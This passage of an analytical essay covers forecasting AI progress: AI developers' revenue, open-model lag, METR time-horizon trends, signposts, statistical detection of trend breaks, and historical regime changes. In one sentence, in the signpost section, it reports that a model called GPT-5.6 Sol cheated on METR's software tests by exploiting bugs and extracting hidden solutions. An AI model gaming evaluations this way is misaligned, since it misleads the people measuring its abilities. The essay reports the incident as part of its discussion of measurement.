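These rates can't be compared directly with Matsuoka's thresholds, which are in tokens. He recommends measuring demand in dollars as well, but gives no dollar threshold. A simple one would be that revenue should grow at least as fast as capacity, which in his model grows about 1.4-fold a year on average to 2029. Both rates are above that, but the test is generous because it assumes that today's revenue already covers the cost of today's capacity, but OpenAI's adjusted operating loss in the third quarter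 was slightly larger than its revenue.

People familiar with the matter told the *Wall Street Journal* that OpenAI's stall was largely due to a poor reception for its latest model, GPT-6.2. Sales had surged after GPT-6 came out in September, so customers apparently respond to a better or worse model within weeks. One developer's sales can therefore stall while the market keeps growing, so forecasters should track combined revenue as well as each company's.

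The stall may show that something other than computing capacity now limits OpenAI's sales. In Storyboard18's *OpenAI revenue tops $20 billion as computing capacity triples*, finance chief Sarah Friar says revenue had closely tracked computing capacity. Both roughly tripled between 2024 and 2025. If a shortage of capacity had still been holding back sales in autumn 2026, a disappointing model would probably not have stopped sales growth so abruptly.

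Prices are also showing early signs of pressure. OpenAI cut prices on some models to compete with cheaper alternatives, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates* (2026). In November, Anthropic released a cheaper version of its Fable model as some customers reduced their spending. Matsuoka would count price cuts of more than 30% on flagship models as the start of coupled pricing. He expects a crash to begin with two quarters of token growth below about 1.7-fold a year, together with premium prices falling towards ordinary ones. Revenue alone can't rule this out, because it doesn't show whether customers are giving AI fewer tasks or using fewer tokens per task.

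Investors have already become more cautious about OpenAI. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round even after lowering its target valuation. The company expected to use $45 billion of cash in 2026. Its balance sheet of about $130 billion would last almost three years at that rate, so a funding problem might not affect its training runs until well after outsiders had noticed it. Anthropic, by contrast, raised $81 billion from its public offering in November, and by early December its shares were 45% above the offering price.

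### DeepSeek in January 2025

Investors had already had reason to question their beliefs about the industry. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming benchmarks. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, cutting its market value by about $590 billion, then the largest one-day loss in stock market history. Shares in the power companies Constellation and Vistra fell by more than 20%.

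The explanation that spread that weekend was that DeepSeek had trained a leading model for under $6 million, so the industry would need far fewer chips and power plants. The figure was for V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying 2.8 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It covered only the final training run, and DeepSeek stated in its technical report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments.

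DeepSeek had published V3's training cost in a report in late December. Share prices moved a month later, just after the company's app reached the top of Apple's American download chart. R1 was new, but the cost figure wasn't, which suggests that few investors had been watching training costs even though their valuations depended on them. In an essay that January, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that the cost of a given level of capability had been falling about fourfold a year, and that V3 was roughly on that trend. He had an interest in saying so, but anyone could have checked the trend beforehand.

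Investors feared that American developers would lose their comfortable lead over open-weight models and that demand for computing would stop growing, but the two turned out to be separate. The lead looked less secure as Chinese open-weight models went from less than 2% of OpenRouter's tokens in late 2024 to more than half by early 2026. Demand for computing kept growing. The largest American technology companies kept or raised their spending plans in the weeks after the fears arose, and Nvidia became the first company worth $4 trillion in July 2025.

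Prices fell in 2025. OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January at $4.40 per million output tokens, and in June it cut the price of its stronger o3 model by 80%. Its annualised revenue still more than tripled that year, from $6 billion to over $20 billion. This fits the Jevons paradox, although better models also attracted customers.

The recovery doesn't prove that the sell-off was a mistake. If investors had previously ignored the possibility that cheap training would halve Nvidia's value, and now gave it a probability of about one third, a 17% fall would have been right. A single good outcome can't show that one third was too high. The timing is stronger evidence against the market, because investors who knew what their valuations depended on would have had reason to react in December.

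### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI estimated in November 2024 that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, it used its capability index to put the average lag at about three months, but that measurement is now more than a year old. The AI Futures Project cites a seven-month lag of Chinese models behind American ones, which may be a better guide to the present because Chinese companies now make the leading open-weight models. Together, the two estimates suggest a lag of three to seven months.

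The lag of open models behind the frontier limits how long a developer can charge a premium for a new model. Matsuoka expects the cost of a frontier training run to rise from $1.5 billion in 2026 to between $18 billion and $38 billion in 2030. Over the same period, he expects the cost of matching the previous frontier by building on open models to fall from $40 million to about $5 million. Anthropic reportedly keeps 85% of its revenue after the direct costs of serving customers. At that margin, a developer with a three-month lead would need $21 billion to $45 billion in sales during those months to pay for the 2030 run. With a seven-month lead, it would need $9 billion to $19 billion a quarter. The actual figure is probably several times higher, because experiments and failed runs cost much more than the final run.

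Some customers stay with closed models even when an open model catches up. Matsuoka reports that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, matched or beat leading closed models on benchmarks for long programming tasks at about a sixth of the price. Anthropic's revenue still grew by almost half in the following quarter. Benchmarks may miss differences in reliability that matter to businesses, and switching suppliers takes time.

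Some of Anthropic's revenue may be helping competitors catch up. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service. That is about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of the $33 billion in revenue for the first nine months. These customers probably include other developers who train their own models on Claude's answers. Anthropic could protect its lead by cutting them off, but it would lose the income.

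## Noticing a shift early and updating afterwards

Memory prices, court rulings and developers' revenue make news every week, and most of it should not change a forecast of AI progress. A forecaster who follows the news without a plan can explain away every bad sign or revise the forecast after each one. Deciding beforehand which observations would show that a dependency is failing helps avoid both mistakes. Some breaks in the trend will still have causes that nobody was watching, so the forecaster also needs a way to detect breaks from the trend itself.

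### Writing a signpost

A signpost is an event or threshold, named in advance, that shows an assumption is becoming weaker or stronger. Dewar and colleagues require the sign to be genuine and unambiguous, and they expect ambiguity to be the harder problem. In one of their scenarios for the US Army, the United Nations replaces the United States as the world's policeman. A single UN intervention would not show that this had happened, and they doubt that seven in a row would.

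A signpost for a forecast needs an observable threshold, a source, a date, and a warning time longer than the response takes. A good one for the growth of training compute might read:

*If the capital spending that Alphabet, Amazon and Meta plan for 2027, as announced by mid-February 2027, is less than 10% above their 2026 total, lower the forecast of computing power for 2028.*

Anyone can add up the three companies' figures. A new data centre takes one to two years to build, so a cut in spending plans would reduce computing power a year or more later. That delay leaves plenty of time to revise a forecast, and probably enough for a company to secure capacity elsewhere. The threshold is above zero because memory has become more expensive, so slightly higher spending might not buy any more chips. The companies could change their plans during the year, so the forecaster should check again each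 quarter.

A bad signpost can look as exact as a good one. Suppose a forecaster decides to act if METR measures a time horizon above 32 hours by the end of 2027. This signpost has a threshold, a source and a date, but METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that METR's estimate for that model ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how METR scored its cheating, so the model could fall on either side of the threshold. The model exploited bugs and extracted hidden solutions, so a high score might not reflect its ability. A long time horizon also gives no warning of faster progress, because the progress has already happened by the time METR measures it.

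Some of the best signposts are events far removed from the quantity that matters. Dewar and colleagues describe how Shell considered building a multibillion-dollar platform for a gas field off Norway. European countries had informally limited Soviet oil and gas to 35% of their markets, and Shell worried that better relations would end the limit and push down prices. Its planners worked out what Soviet reform would look like and listed people who might lead it, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985, Gorbachev made Aganbegyan his chief economic adviser, so Shell could see the risk growing while gas prices were still high. This is only one success, and Dewar and colleagues took it from a book that promotes this kind of planning.

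Whether to wait for a signpost depends on estimates of how soon the assumption could fail, how much warning the signpost would give, and how long the response takes. If the warning leaves enough time to respond, the forecaster or planner can wait. If it's too short, the response has to begin now. If there is no warning, waiting is safe only when the response would still work after the failure.

New military technology shows why a single assumption may need several signposts. Armies usually demonstrate a new weapon well before they deploy it, so their rivals can roughly estimate when it will be deployed. But a weapon's effectiveness can also be first demonstrated in battle, as happened with anti-tank weapons in the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. Dewar and colleagues therefore recommend some preparation before any sign appears. Export controls that take effect on the day the government publishes them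 also call for such preparation.

### What forecast errors reveal

If no signpost reveals a shift in advance, the next evidence of one is the forecast's errors. A single large error followed by ordinary ones suggests a one-off event or a measurement mistake. A run of errors in the same direction suggests a break in the trend. If those errors stay about the same size, the level has probably jumped, and if they keep growing, the growth rate has probably changed.

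Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2025), in *Forecasting UK Inflation over 2021–2024*, base a procedure on errors that keep growing:

1. When an error is too large to be a likely accident, add an indicator to the model, a variable that equals one in that month and zero in every other. It absorbs the error, so the surprising month doesn't affect the estimated trend.
2. Forecast the next month with the old trend. If the error is again large and has the same sign, add another indicator.
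3. After two or three such errors, replace the indicators with a new trend that starts when the errors began. If the indicators no longer improve the fit, use the new trend for forecasting.

They tested this on British consumer prices, starting with a model fitted to data from 2010 to March 2021. By the end of that period, the model's estimated trend was a price rise of only 0.85% a year. In April, prices were about 0.8% higher than the forecast, almost four times the model's typical error, and the May forecast was also much too low. A new trend estimated from just two months of data then forecast prices through September with a typical error of 0.15%.

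Three more breaks followed, in autumn 2021, in spring 2022 after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and in October 2023, when prices began to rise more slowly. The trend that Castle and colleagues fitted in spring 2022 stayed fairly accurate for 17 months, through the peak of inflation and much of its fall. The four breaks caused seven large errors in total, whereas an unchanged model would have been inaccurate for years.

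The procedure is better described as a fast way to recover from a break than as the early-warning system Castle and colleagues suggest it could be. Each alarm came after prices had already left the old trend, and they call the breaks essentially unpredictable. They also ran the test afterwards, knowing the outcomes, and chose curves that rise quickly and then flatten for three of the new trends and a straight line for the fourth. Someone working in 2022 might have chosen differently.

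Their simulations used 10,000 artificial series, each with 80 observations before its growth rate changed, and a test that raises a false alarm about 1% of the time. The test found breaks of almost any size within four or five observations. One observation after the break was enough to estimate a useful new trend if the change in growth per period was at least twice the noise, and two were enough for moderate breaks. Adding an indicator for the latest surprise made forecasts slightly worse than making no correction, so indicators help detect a break but don't correct the forecast by themselves.

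The false-alarm rate applies to each observation, so it adds up. Someone who tests monthly at the 1% level has an 11% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, and 45% in five years. Two false alarms in a row in the same direction are much rarer, about one in 20,000, but only if the errors are independent. In the British model of spring 2022, however, errors were correlated from one month to the next.

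### How long a faster AI trend stays hidden

The same reasoning gives a rough detection time for AI trends. If a quantity used to double every *d*₁ months and now doubles every *d*₂ months, then after *t* months

gap between outcome and forecast = *t* × (1/*d*₂ − 1/*d*₁) doublings

Suppose the doubling time of time horizons falls from seven months to four. The gap between the new trend and the old one then grows by 1/4 − 1/7, or about 0.107 doublings a month. If the measurement noise (the standard deviation of the errors) is half a doubling, the gap takes 1/0.107, or about nine months, to reach twice the noise, which is one doubling.

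| Months since the change | Doublings on the old trend | Actual doublings | Gap | Outcome divided by forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.32 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 0.86 | 1.50 | 0.64 | 1.56 |
| 9 | 1.29 | 2.25 | 0.96 | 1.95 |
| 12 | 1.71 | 3.00 | 1.29 | 2.44 |

Half a doubling is a realistic standard deviation for the noise. METR (2026) notes that its confidence intervals often extend a factor of two in both directions, which is one doubling, or about two standard deviations. More frequent measurements would make the change detectable sooner. With one new frontier model a month and independent errors, it would show in a fitted line after about six months. But developers release frontier models less often than that, and METR tests them all on largely the same tasks, so the errors are probably not independent.

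The noise also grows when models approach the limit of what a test can measure. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.7 doublings, which implies noise of almost one doubling. At that level, the same change would take about 18 months to detect.

When the gap reaches one doubling, the forecaster has to decide how far to revise. The table shows how wrong each choice would be a year later. In the last column, growth never changed and the latest measurement was one doubling too high by chance.

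| Revision after about nine months | Error a year later if growth really changed | Error a year later if it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 times too low | None |
| Start from the latest measurement, keep the old growth rate | 2.4 times too low | 2 times too high |
| Start from the latest measurement, use the average of the two growth rates | 1.6 times too low | 3.1 times too high |
| Start from the latest measurement, use the new growth rate | None | 4.9 times too high |

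None of the possible revisions is safe in both cases, so the choice depends on how likely the change is to be real. A forecaster who is unsure can weight the two growth rates by their probabilities. The calculation should average doublings per month, not doubling times. With equal weights, doubling times of seven and four months then combine to about 5.1 months, whereas averaging the times directly would give 5.5. Starting the forecast from a line fitted to several recent models, instead of from the latest model alone, also makes the error from a false alarm much smaller.

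### METR's changing doubling times

METR's first paper on time horizons already noted in March 2025 that growth might have sped up the year before. In January 2026, METR (2026) increased its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and estimated the trend again. The doubling time depends on both the starting year and the tasks:

| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
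| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (with old estimates for models before 2023) |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The most striking contrast in this table, between seven months and three, comes entirely from the starting year, because both figures use the new tasks. The later start also accounts for about two thirds of the change from 165 days (old tasks, since 2023) to 89 days (new tasks, since 2024), and the new tasks account for the rest.

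The new tasks changed the trend by changing the scores of existing models. They lowered the original GPT-4's estimated time horizon from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes and raised GPT-5's from 138 to 214 minutes. Based on these two models alone, which came out 29 months apart, the time horizon doubled every 6.2 months on the old tasks and every 4.9 months on the new ones.

A real acceleration would produce the same pattern, so using a later starting year isn't a mistake in itself. But people can choose the year after seeing the results, and a short period contains few models. For the period since 2023, METR's confidence intervals overlap, at 129 to 211 days with the old tasks and 107 to 161 days with the new ones. METR gave no interval for the period since 2024, which produces the most dramatic figure.

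METR's correction of March 2026 matters less for the trend. Its fitting procedure had wrongly penalized steep curves. This made each model's success rate appear to decline more gradually as tasks got longer, and for the strongest models it moved the 50% point to longer tasks. Removing the penalty cut recent time horizons by up to 20%. Over two years, a horizon that doubles every 89 days completes 8.2 doublings. A 20% cut at the end removes 0.3 of them, so the doubling time would rise to about 93 days.

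Other reasonable choices would cut the latest values more. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowers Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon by 40%, from 12 hours to just over seven, but would raise the two-year doubling time only from 89 days to about 98. So these choices greatly affect how capable the newest model looks, but they can't raise the doubling time to seven months.

Saturation is a more serious problem because it affects whichever models are newest. METR found that if it counted every attempt by Opus 4.6 at tasks shorter than 15 minutes as a success, the model's time horizon would fall from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve so that it crosses 50% at a longer task length, and removing those failures therefore lowers the estimate. The easy tasks would have less influence if there were more hard tasks near the crossing point.

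The lengths of the hard tasks are also uncertain. As of January, METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. It found that about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The longest tasks are likely to include some whose length METR has overestimated, which inflates the scores of models that can do them. METR's rough correction would lower the best models' time horizons by about 30%, but METR couldn't rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

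A saturated test can make progress appear to speed up when it hasn't, or hide a real speed-up. Lee concluded in April 2026 that nobody could tell whether the apparent speed-up of the previous few months was real or a statistical artifact. The essay *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that the measurements show a trend over several years but are too noisy to show one over shorter periods. The two scores for GPT-5.6 Sol differ by about 4.6 doublings, or more than 18 months of progress at one doubling every four months.

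Adding newer models has hardly changed the longer trends. Poleg, whose website tracks economic indicators of AI, reports that METR's fitted doubling times, using data to April 2026, are about 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023. Growth since 2023 therefore seems faster than the old seven-month rate, with a doubling time of four to five and a half months. The evidence for a three-month doubling time is much weaker.

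### Epoch AI's dates for the acceleration

Other measures support a speed-up around 2024, but they don't establish an exact date. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* places it in April 2024 and finds that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index grew about 90% faster after that. A later analysis by Epoch AI dates the start of the current trend, 14 points a year, to September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Non-reasoning models have gained only 6 points a year.

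The data can barely separate these two dates, April and September, which are five months apart. The index gives the first reasoning model, o1-mini, a 90% interval about five points wide, which implies noise of roughly 1.5 points. If growth rises from 6 to 14 points a year, the new trend takes four to five months to exceed the old one by twice that noise.

The date still matters because it affects the explanation. If the acceleration began in April, reasoning models can't be the whole cause, since none were public yet. Starting the trend in September assumes that reasoning models were the whole cause. Epoch AI tested several curves on four measures and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of them. Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models fitted those three best, with reasoning models making a one-time jump and then improving two to three times as fast. But other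 accelerating curves did almost as well on any single measure, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate.

The three measures aren't fully independent, since one is METR's time horizon. The other two are the general index and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Still, the change appears in tests with different tasks and scoring, and with both versions of METR's tasks, so a late starting year or one saturated test is unlikely to explain all of it.

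### Measurements since September 2026

Newer data may show a second acceleration, beginning in late 2025. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, and it too depends on where the break in the trend is placed. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, it published several estimates of the trend in its own version of the index. Growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the break one model later, at Opus 4.6. There were hardly any data after the later break, so one strong model determined the higher estimate.

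The 1.9-fold speed-up in METR's November assessment is based on more data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis choices, and was only 1.4 when METR included every developer's models. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

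Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. METR also gave very little weight to informal polls in which employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. The polls took little effort to answer, and faster individual work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

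Outsiders cannot see some of the evidence of a shift. The technical report on Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released. thezvi argues that these models rule out the view that progress jumped once and then returned to its old rate. A forecaster who sees only public models may therefore notice an acceleration months after the developer does.

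METR's public time horizons can't confirm or reject this second acceleration yet. If the growth rate had doubled in October 2025, from one doubling every 131 days, time horizons would have been about 1.4 doublings above the earlier trend by April 2026. That gap would need to be 1.9 doublings to be twice the noise in the Opus 4.6 measurement. METR's late November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, describes capabilities relevant to AI research as "improving rapidly" and "getting harder to measure". By contrast, Naam finds that the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems complete with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend implied.

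The acceleration of 2024 is well enough supported to replace the old trend in a forecast. The acceleration since late 2025 probably deserves only partial weight for the industry as a whole, and more for Anthropic. Four months of company data are not enough to tell whether progress on real tasks has diverged from progress on benchmarks.

### Signals before a break

So far, every method based on the data has detected a break only after it began. Some researchers believe that certain systems also behave differently before a break. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer et al., 2009) describes lakes, climates and other systems that recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point. The effects of these disturbances then accumulate, so fluctuations grow and each value becomes more similar to the one before it.

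A simple model shows the effect. Suppose a system keeps a share *a* of its distance from normal in each period and then receives a random shock with variance *s*². Its long-run variance is

*s*²/(1 − *a*²)

As recovery slows and *a* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance roughly quadruples, even though the shocks stay the same size. A researcher can measure this increase without knowing what causes the tipping point.

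Historical examples of rising variance may be misleading. *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) simulated populations that weren't approaching a tipping point but occasionally collapsed by chance. Among the populations that collapsed, many showed the supposed warning signs beforehand. A chance collapse usually needs several bad shocks in a row, and such a run looks a lot like slow recovery. Researchers who study famous collapses also look only at cases that collapsed, so they learn how often a signal comes before a collapse but not how often a collapse follows the signal, which is what a forecaster needs to know.

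The method is also a poor fit for most AI trends. It needs a long series of frequent measurements, and METR's January estimates covered only 14 models. It applies to systems that drift towards a threshold, but a new law or training method can break a trend without that drift. It may have some use in markets with daily prices, such as the one for memory chips, but it would give no warning of a sudden change in export policy.

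*Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2019) avoids the selection problem by starting from the signal. It identifies every American industry between 1926 and 2014 whose share prices at least doubled within two years and also beat the market by at least 100 percentage points. In 21 of the 40 cases, prices fell by at least 40% within the next two years, which the paper defines as a crash. The chance of a crash was about 80% after a rise of 150%.

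A steep rise in AI share prices would therefore be a warning that investment might fall. But 19 of the 40 industries didn't crash, and average returns after the run-ups were not unusually low. Even when prices did crash, they often kept rising for months first. Greenwood and colleagues found that volatility and the issuance of new shares helped identify the run-ups that ended in a crash, though 40 cases is a small sample for testing several clues. The signal is useful for deciding whether to prepare for a funding shock within two years, but not for predicting the quarter.

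### The cost of false alarms

Even a fairly accurate alarm is often wrong if breaks are rare. Suppose a trend has a 10% chance of breaking each year, and an alarm catches 80% of breaks but also goes off in 10% of the years without one. In 1,000 such years:

- 100 years have a break, and the alarm goes off in 80 of them.
- 900 years have no break, and the alarm goes off in 90 of them.
- The alarm is therefore right in 80 of 170 cases, or 47%.

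How often the alarm is right depends heavily on how often breaks occur. With a yearly chance of 5%, the same alarm would be right 30% of the time, and with a yearly chance of 30%, it would be right 77% of the time. Reducing false alarms helps more than improving detection. An alarm that caught every break would still be right 53% of the time, while one that caught 80% of breaks but went off falsely in 5% of quiet years would be right 64% of the time.

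An alarm that is right 47% of the time can still be valuable, because it raises the probability of a break from 10% to 47%. If the alarm doesn't sound, the probability falls to about 2%. Whether to act depends on the cost. If preparing costs a fifth of the loss it would prevent, it's worthwhile whenever the probability is above 20%. At 47%, it makes sense to take an inexpensive step such as checking the data more often, but probably not to cancel a data centre.

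Watching more signposts produces more false alarms. If ten independent signposts each give a false alarm in 10% of quiet years, at least one will do so in about 65% of those years. The forecaster can reduce false alarms by waiting for two particular signals to agree. If the two are independent and each is as accurate as the alarm above, a joint alarm is right 88% of the time, but the forecaster misses 36% of breaks instead of 20%. A second signal adds much less if it uses the same data as the first, so a time horizon from METR and an index that includes METR's results shouldn't count as separate confirmations.

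## Past regime changes as tests

Past breaks in technology and markets can show how often forecasters identified the right dependency before it failed. For a fair test, researchers should choose cases without regard to how they ended, for instance by taking every trend in an old industry report. To avoid hindsight bias, they should use only documents written before the outcome. They also need to include predicted breaks that never came. Otherwise, a forecaster who predicts a crash every year gets credit for the one that happened and no blame for the false alarms.

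The tester then asks the same questions of each case. What held the regime in place? Who identified it, and when? Did they get the direction and timing of the change right? Which of Castle and colleagues' six conditions for forecasting a break failed?

Six well-known breaks are useful cases: the end of rising processor clock speeds, the 1973 oil shock, the fall in American house prices, the shortage of silicon for solar panels, the slowdown in training compute after 2018, and the arrival of reasoning models. They fail the first requirement, though, because people remember them for having happened. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, provides some of the missing false alarms, because people have wrongly predicted its end.

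### Processor clock speeds

A processor's clock sets how many steps it performs each second. In the talk *Microprocessors for the New Millennium*, Intel executive Gelsinger (2001) reported that clock frequencies had risen 50-fold in ten years. He attributed a factor of 13 to better manufacturing and a factor of 4 to better chip design.

Chips could speed up this much without overheating because smaller transistors worked at lower voltages. The power that a transistor uses for switching is proportional to

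*C* × *V*² × *f*

where *C* is its electrical capacitance, *V* the supply voltage and *f* the clock frequency. In each generation, manufacturers shrank transistors to about 0.7 of their previous length and width. Capacitance and voltage fell in the same proportion, and the clock could run 1.4 times as fast. Power per transistor therefore fell to 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about half. Each transistor's area also halved, so the chip gave off no more heat per square centimetre than before.

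The regime depended on voltage falling each generation. But transistors designed for very low voltages leak current even when they are off, so engineers couldn't keep lowering voltage at the old rate. Kahng (2002), in *ITRS-2001 Overview*, noted that designers were reducing voltage only to 0.85 of its previous value per generation, to gain speed. If the clock had still doubled each generation, heat per square centimetre would have roughly doubled (0.7 × 0.85² × 2 / 0.7² ≈ 2.1).

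Kahng was presenting the 2001 edition of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, which more than 800 people in the chip industry helped to write. His slides warn that the "power knob" is running out and that the clock can't keep doubling each generation. They also contain the roadmap's official projections, in which it keeps rising steeply. Design & Reuse's *Processor technology pace may slightly accelerate in 2001 technology roadmap* (2001) gives the figures from the previous edition. All speeds are in gigahertz:

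| Year | 1999 roadmap | 2001 roadmap | Intel's fastest desktop processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 2004 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| 2005 | 4.15 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| 2010 | – | 11.5 | 3.6 |
| 2016 | – | 28.8 | 4.0 |

Intel cancelled a 4 GHz version of its Pentium 4 in October 2004 and turned to chips with two processors, or cores. The older roadmap's forecast for 2005 had been closer. Another roadmap line, which Rusu (2001) presented, forecast too low a clock speed for signals crossing the whole chip, at 2.66 GHz in 2008. A tester could therefore judge the industry too optimistic or too cautious, depending on which line they chose.

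Gelsinger contradicted himself in a similar way. He calculated that power would become "prohibitively large" if the trends continued and suggested putting several processors on one chip. Then he predicted clock speeds of 20 to 30 GHz by 2010. He may have been reluctant to forecast cautiously, because Intel's 1989 forecast of over 250 MHz for 2000 had been far too low. His colleague Borkar warned in *A VLSI System Perspective for Microprocessors Beyond 100 nm* that "performance at any cost will not be an option". *Clocking Multi-GHz Systems*, a textbook chapter written when the fastest processors ran slightly above 3 GHz, still gave 10 GHz as the expected speed within five years.

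*Clock Rate versus IPC*, a 2000 paper by Agarwal, Hrishikesh and colleagues outside the industry, forecast that the performance of conventional processors would grow by at most 12.5% a year, instead of the usual 50% to 60%. The paper correctly predicted that growth would slow, but attributed much of the slowdown to slow wires instead of power.

Naffziger told engineers in December 2006 that clock frequencies had "leveled off". The 2007 roadmap cut projected growth in clock speed to about 8% a year and, for the first time, listed maximum power among the reasons. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Executive Summary* (2007) describes a new model in which the number of cores doubles every other generation. Ross's *Why CPU Frequency Stalled* (2008) and the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) both attribute the change to power.

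The fourth condition failed because the forecasters had the information but left it out of the projection. One excuse is that the roadmap's numbers were partly targets for suppliers. Kahng lists "requirement" versus "prediction" among the roadmap's tensions. Nobody gave a good date for the end of the trend either. In his slides, Kahng expected leakage to be a serious problem especially from 2007, but it had already helped to end the trend in 2004.

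### The 1973 oil shock

Oil cost less than $2 a barrel in the 1960s, partly because the United States had spare production capacity. When Arab countries stopped some exports in 1967, American wells made up much of the loss. That spare capacity disappeared when American production peaked in 1970, and by 1972 Texas was letting its wells run at full capacity.

M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, forecast in 1956 that American oil output would peak between about 1965 and 1970. He used the same method to forecast a world peak around 2000, but that peak didn't come.

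In September 1972, Pierre Wack's planning team at Shell told the company's managing directors to expect a sharp rise in oil prices. The team had asked what each exporting country would gain by pumping more. Saudi Arabia had vast reserves but already earned more than it could usefully spend, while countries that needed the money had less oil. According to Wack, continued cheap oil would have required three miracles: enormous new discoveries, exporters willing to use up their reserves for their customers' benefit, and no wars or accidents once spare capacity was gone.

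The team expected prices to jump by about 1975, when exporters and oil companies were due to renegotiate a price agreement. War broke out in October 1973, Arab exporters imposed an embargo, and by January 1974 the official price of Saudi light crude had risen from about $3 to $11.65. Prices jumped as the team expected, but about two years earlier. Its reasoning didn't depend on a war, which only determined when the shortage of spare capacity would matter.

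Most accounts of this success rely on articles that Wack published in 1985, long after the outcome. Shell's scenarios also had no probabilities, so nobody can score them properly. Better evidence is *The Oil Crisis: This Time the Wolf Is Here*, which the American diplomat James Akins published in April 1973. He pointed out that Arab officials had repeatedly threatened to use oil as a weapon. His title alludes to the earlier false alarms, which probably made the warning harder to believe. Three years earlier, a US cabinet task force had expected no substantial rise in world oil prices during the 1970s.

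Shell's forecast did not meet the sixth condition, useful accuracy, because the date of the oil shock was too uncertain. Shell could still benefit from the forecast, since preparing for expensive oil made sense whether the shock came in 1973 or 1975.

### American house prices and the financial crisis

House prices in the United States rose for about a decade before 2006. A borrower who couldn't make the payments could usually sell the house or borrow more against it, so even risky loans rarely lost much money. This depended on house prices not falling nationwide, which they had not done by much since the 1930s.

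The economist Dean Baker called the rise in US house prices a bubble in August 2002. Prices kept rising for almost four years, by roughly half, and then fell by about 27%. Baker was right that prices were out of line with rents and would fall. But without adjusting for inflation, the national average never returned to its August 2002 level, so someone who sold a typical house on his advice could not have bought it back for less. In December 2004, Jonathan McCarthy and Richard Peach, two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found little evidence of a bubble.

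Some people in the industry had already measured how much depended on prices. In 2008, Kristopher Gerardi and colleagues republished a Lehman Brothers analysis from August 2005 that estimated losses on risky mortgages:

| House prices | Lehman's probability | Loans lost |
|---|---|---|
| Rise 11% a year | 15% | 1.4% |
| Rise 8% a year | 15% | 3.2% |
| Growth slows to 5% a year | 50% | 5.6% |
| Flat for three years | 15% | 11.1% |
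| Fall 5% a year for three years | 5% | 17.1% |

Lehman's analysts therefore knew which dependency mattered and roughly how much. They erred in giving the worst case only a 5% chance, and even that case was milder than what happened. In June 2007, the fund manager Robert Rodriguez described a simpler test. His colleague had asked the rating agency Fitch what would happen to its model if house prices fell 1% to 2% a year for a long time. Fitch's staff replied that the model would break down completely, yet investors still relied on Fitch's ratings.

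The fall in house prices and the collapse of the banking system were also separate breaks. Castle and colleagues point out that the crisis depended partly on policy decisions that could have gone another way. The American authorities helped arrange a takeover of the bank Bear Stearns in March 2008 but let Lehman fail in September. A forecaster in 2005 could have predicted the price fall from public data, but not which banks the government would rescue. The sixth condition failed for house prices. The crisis also failed the third, because few outsiders knew about the loans that banks kept off their balance sheets.

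### The polysilicon shortage

Most solar panels start as polysilicon, a very pure form of silicon that chip makers also use. In the 1990s, solar companies relied largely on silicon that chip makers had rejected or didn't need. Panel prices had fallen by about 20% with every doubling of total production, and forecasters extended this learning curve into the future.

In 2002, Peter Woditsch and Wolfgang Koch argued that a growing solar industry would need its own supply of silicon. Their warning came a little early, because the slump in chip sales after 2000 had left a surplus of silicon. Germany raised its payments for solar electricity in 2004, and demand jumped. A polysilicon plant takes two to three years to build, so supply couldn't keep up, much as with memory chips in 2026. The price on the open market rose from about $30 a kilogram to more than $400 in 2008, and panel prices stopped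 falling for several years.

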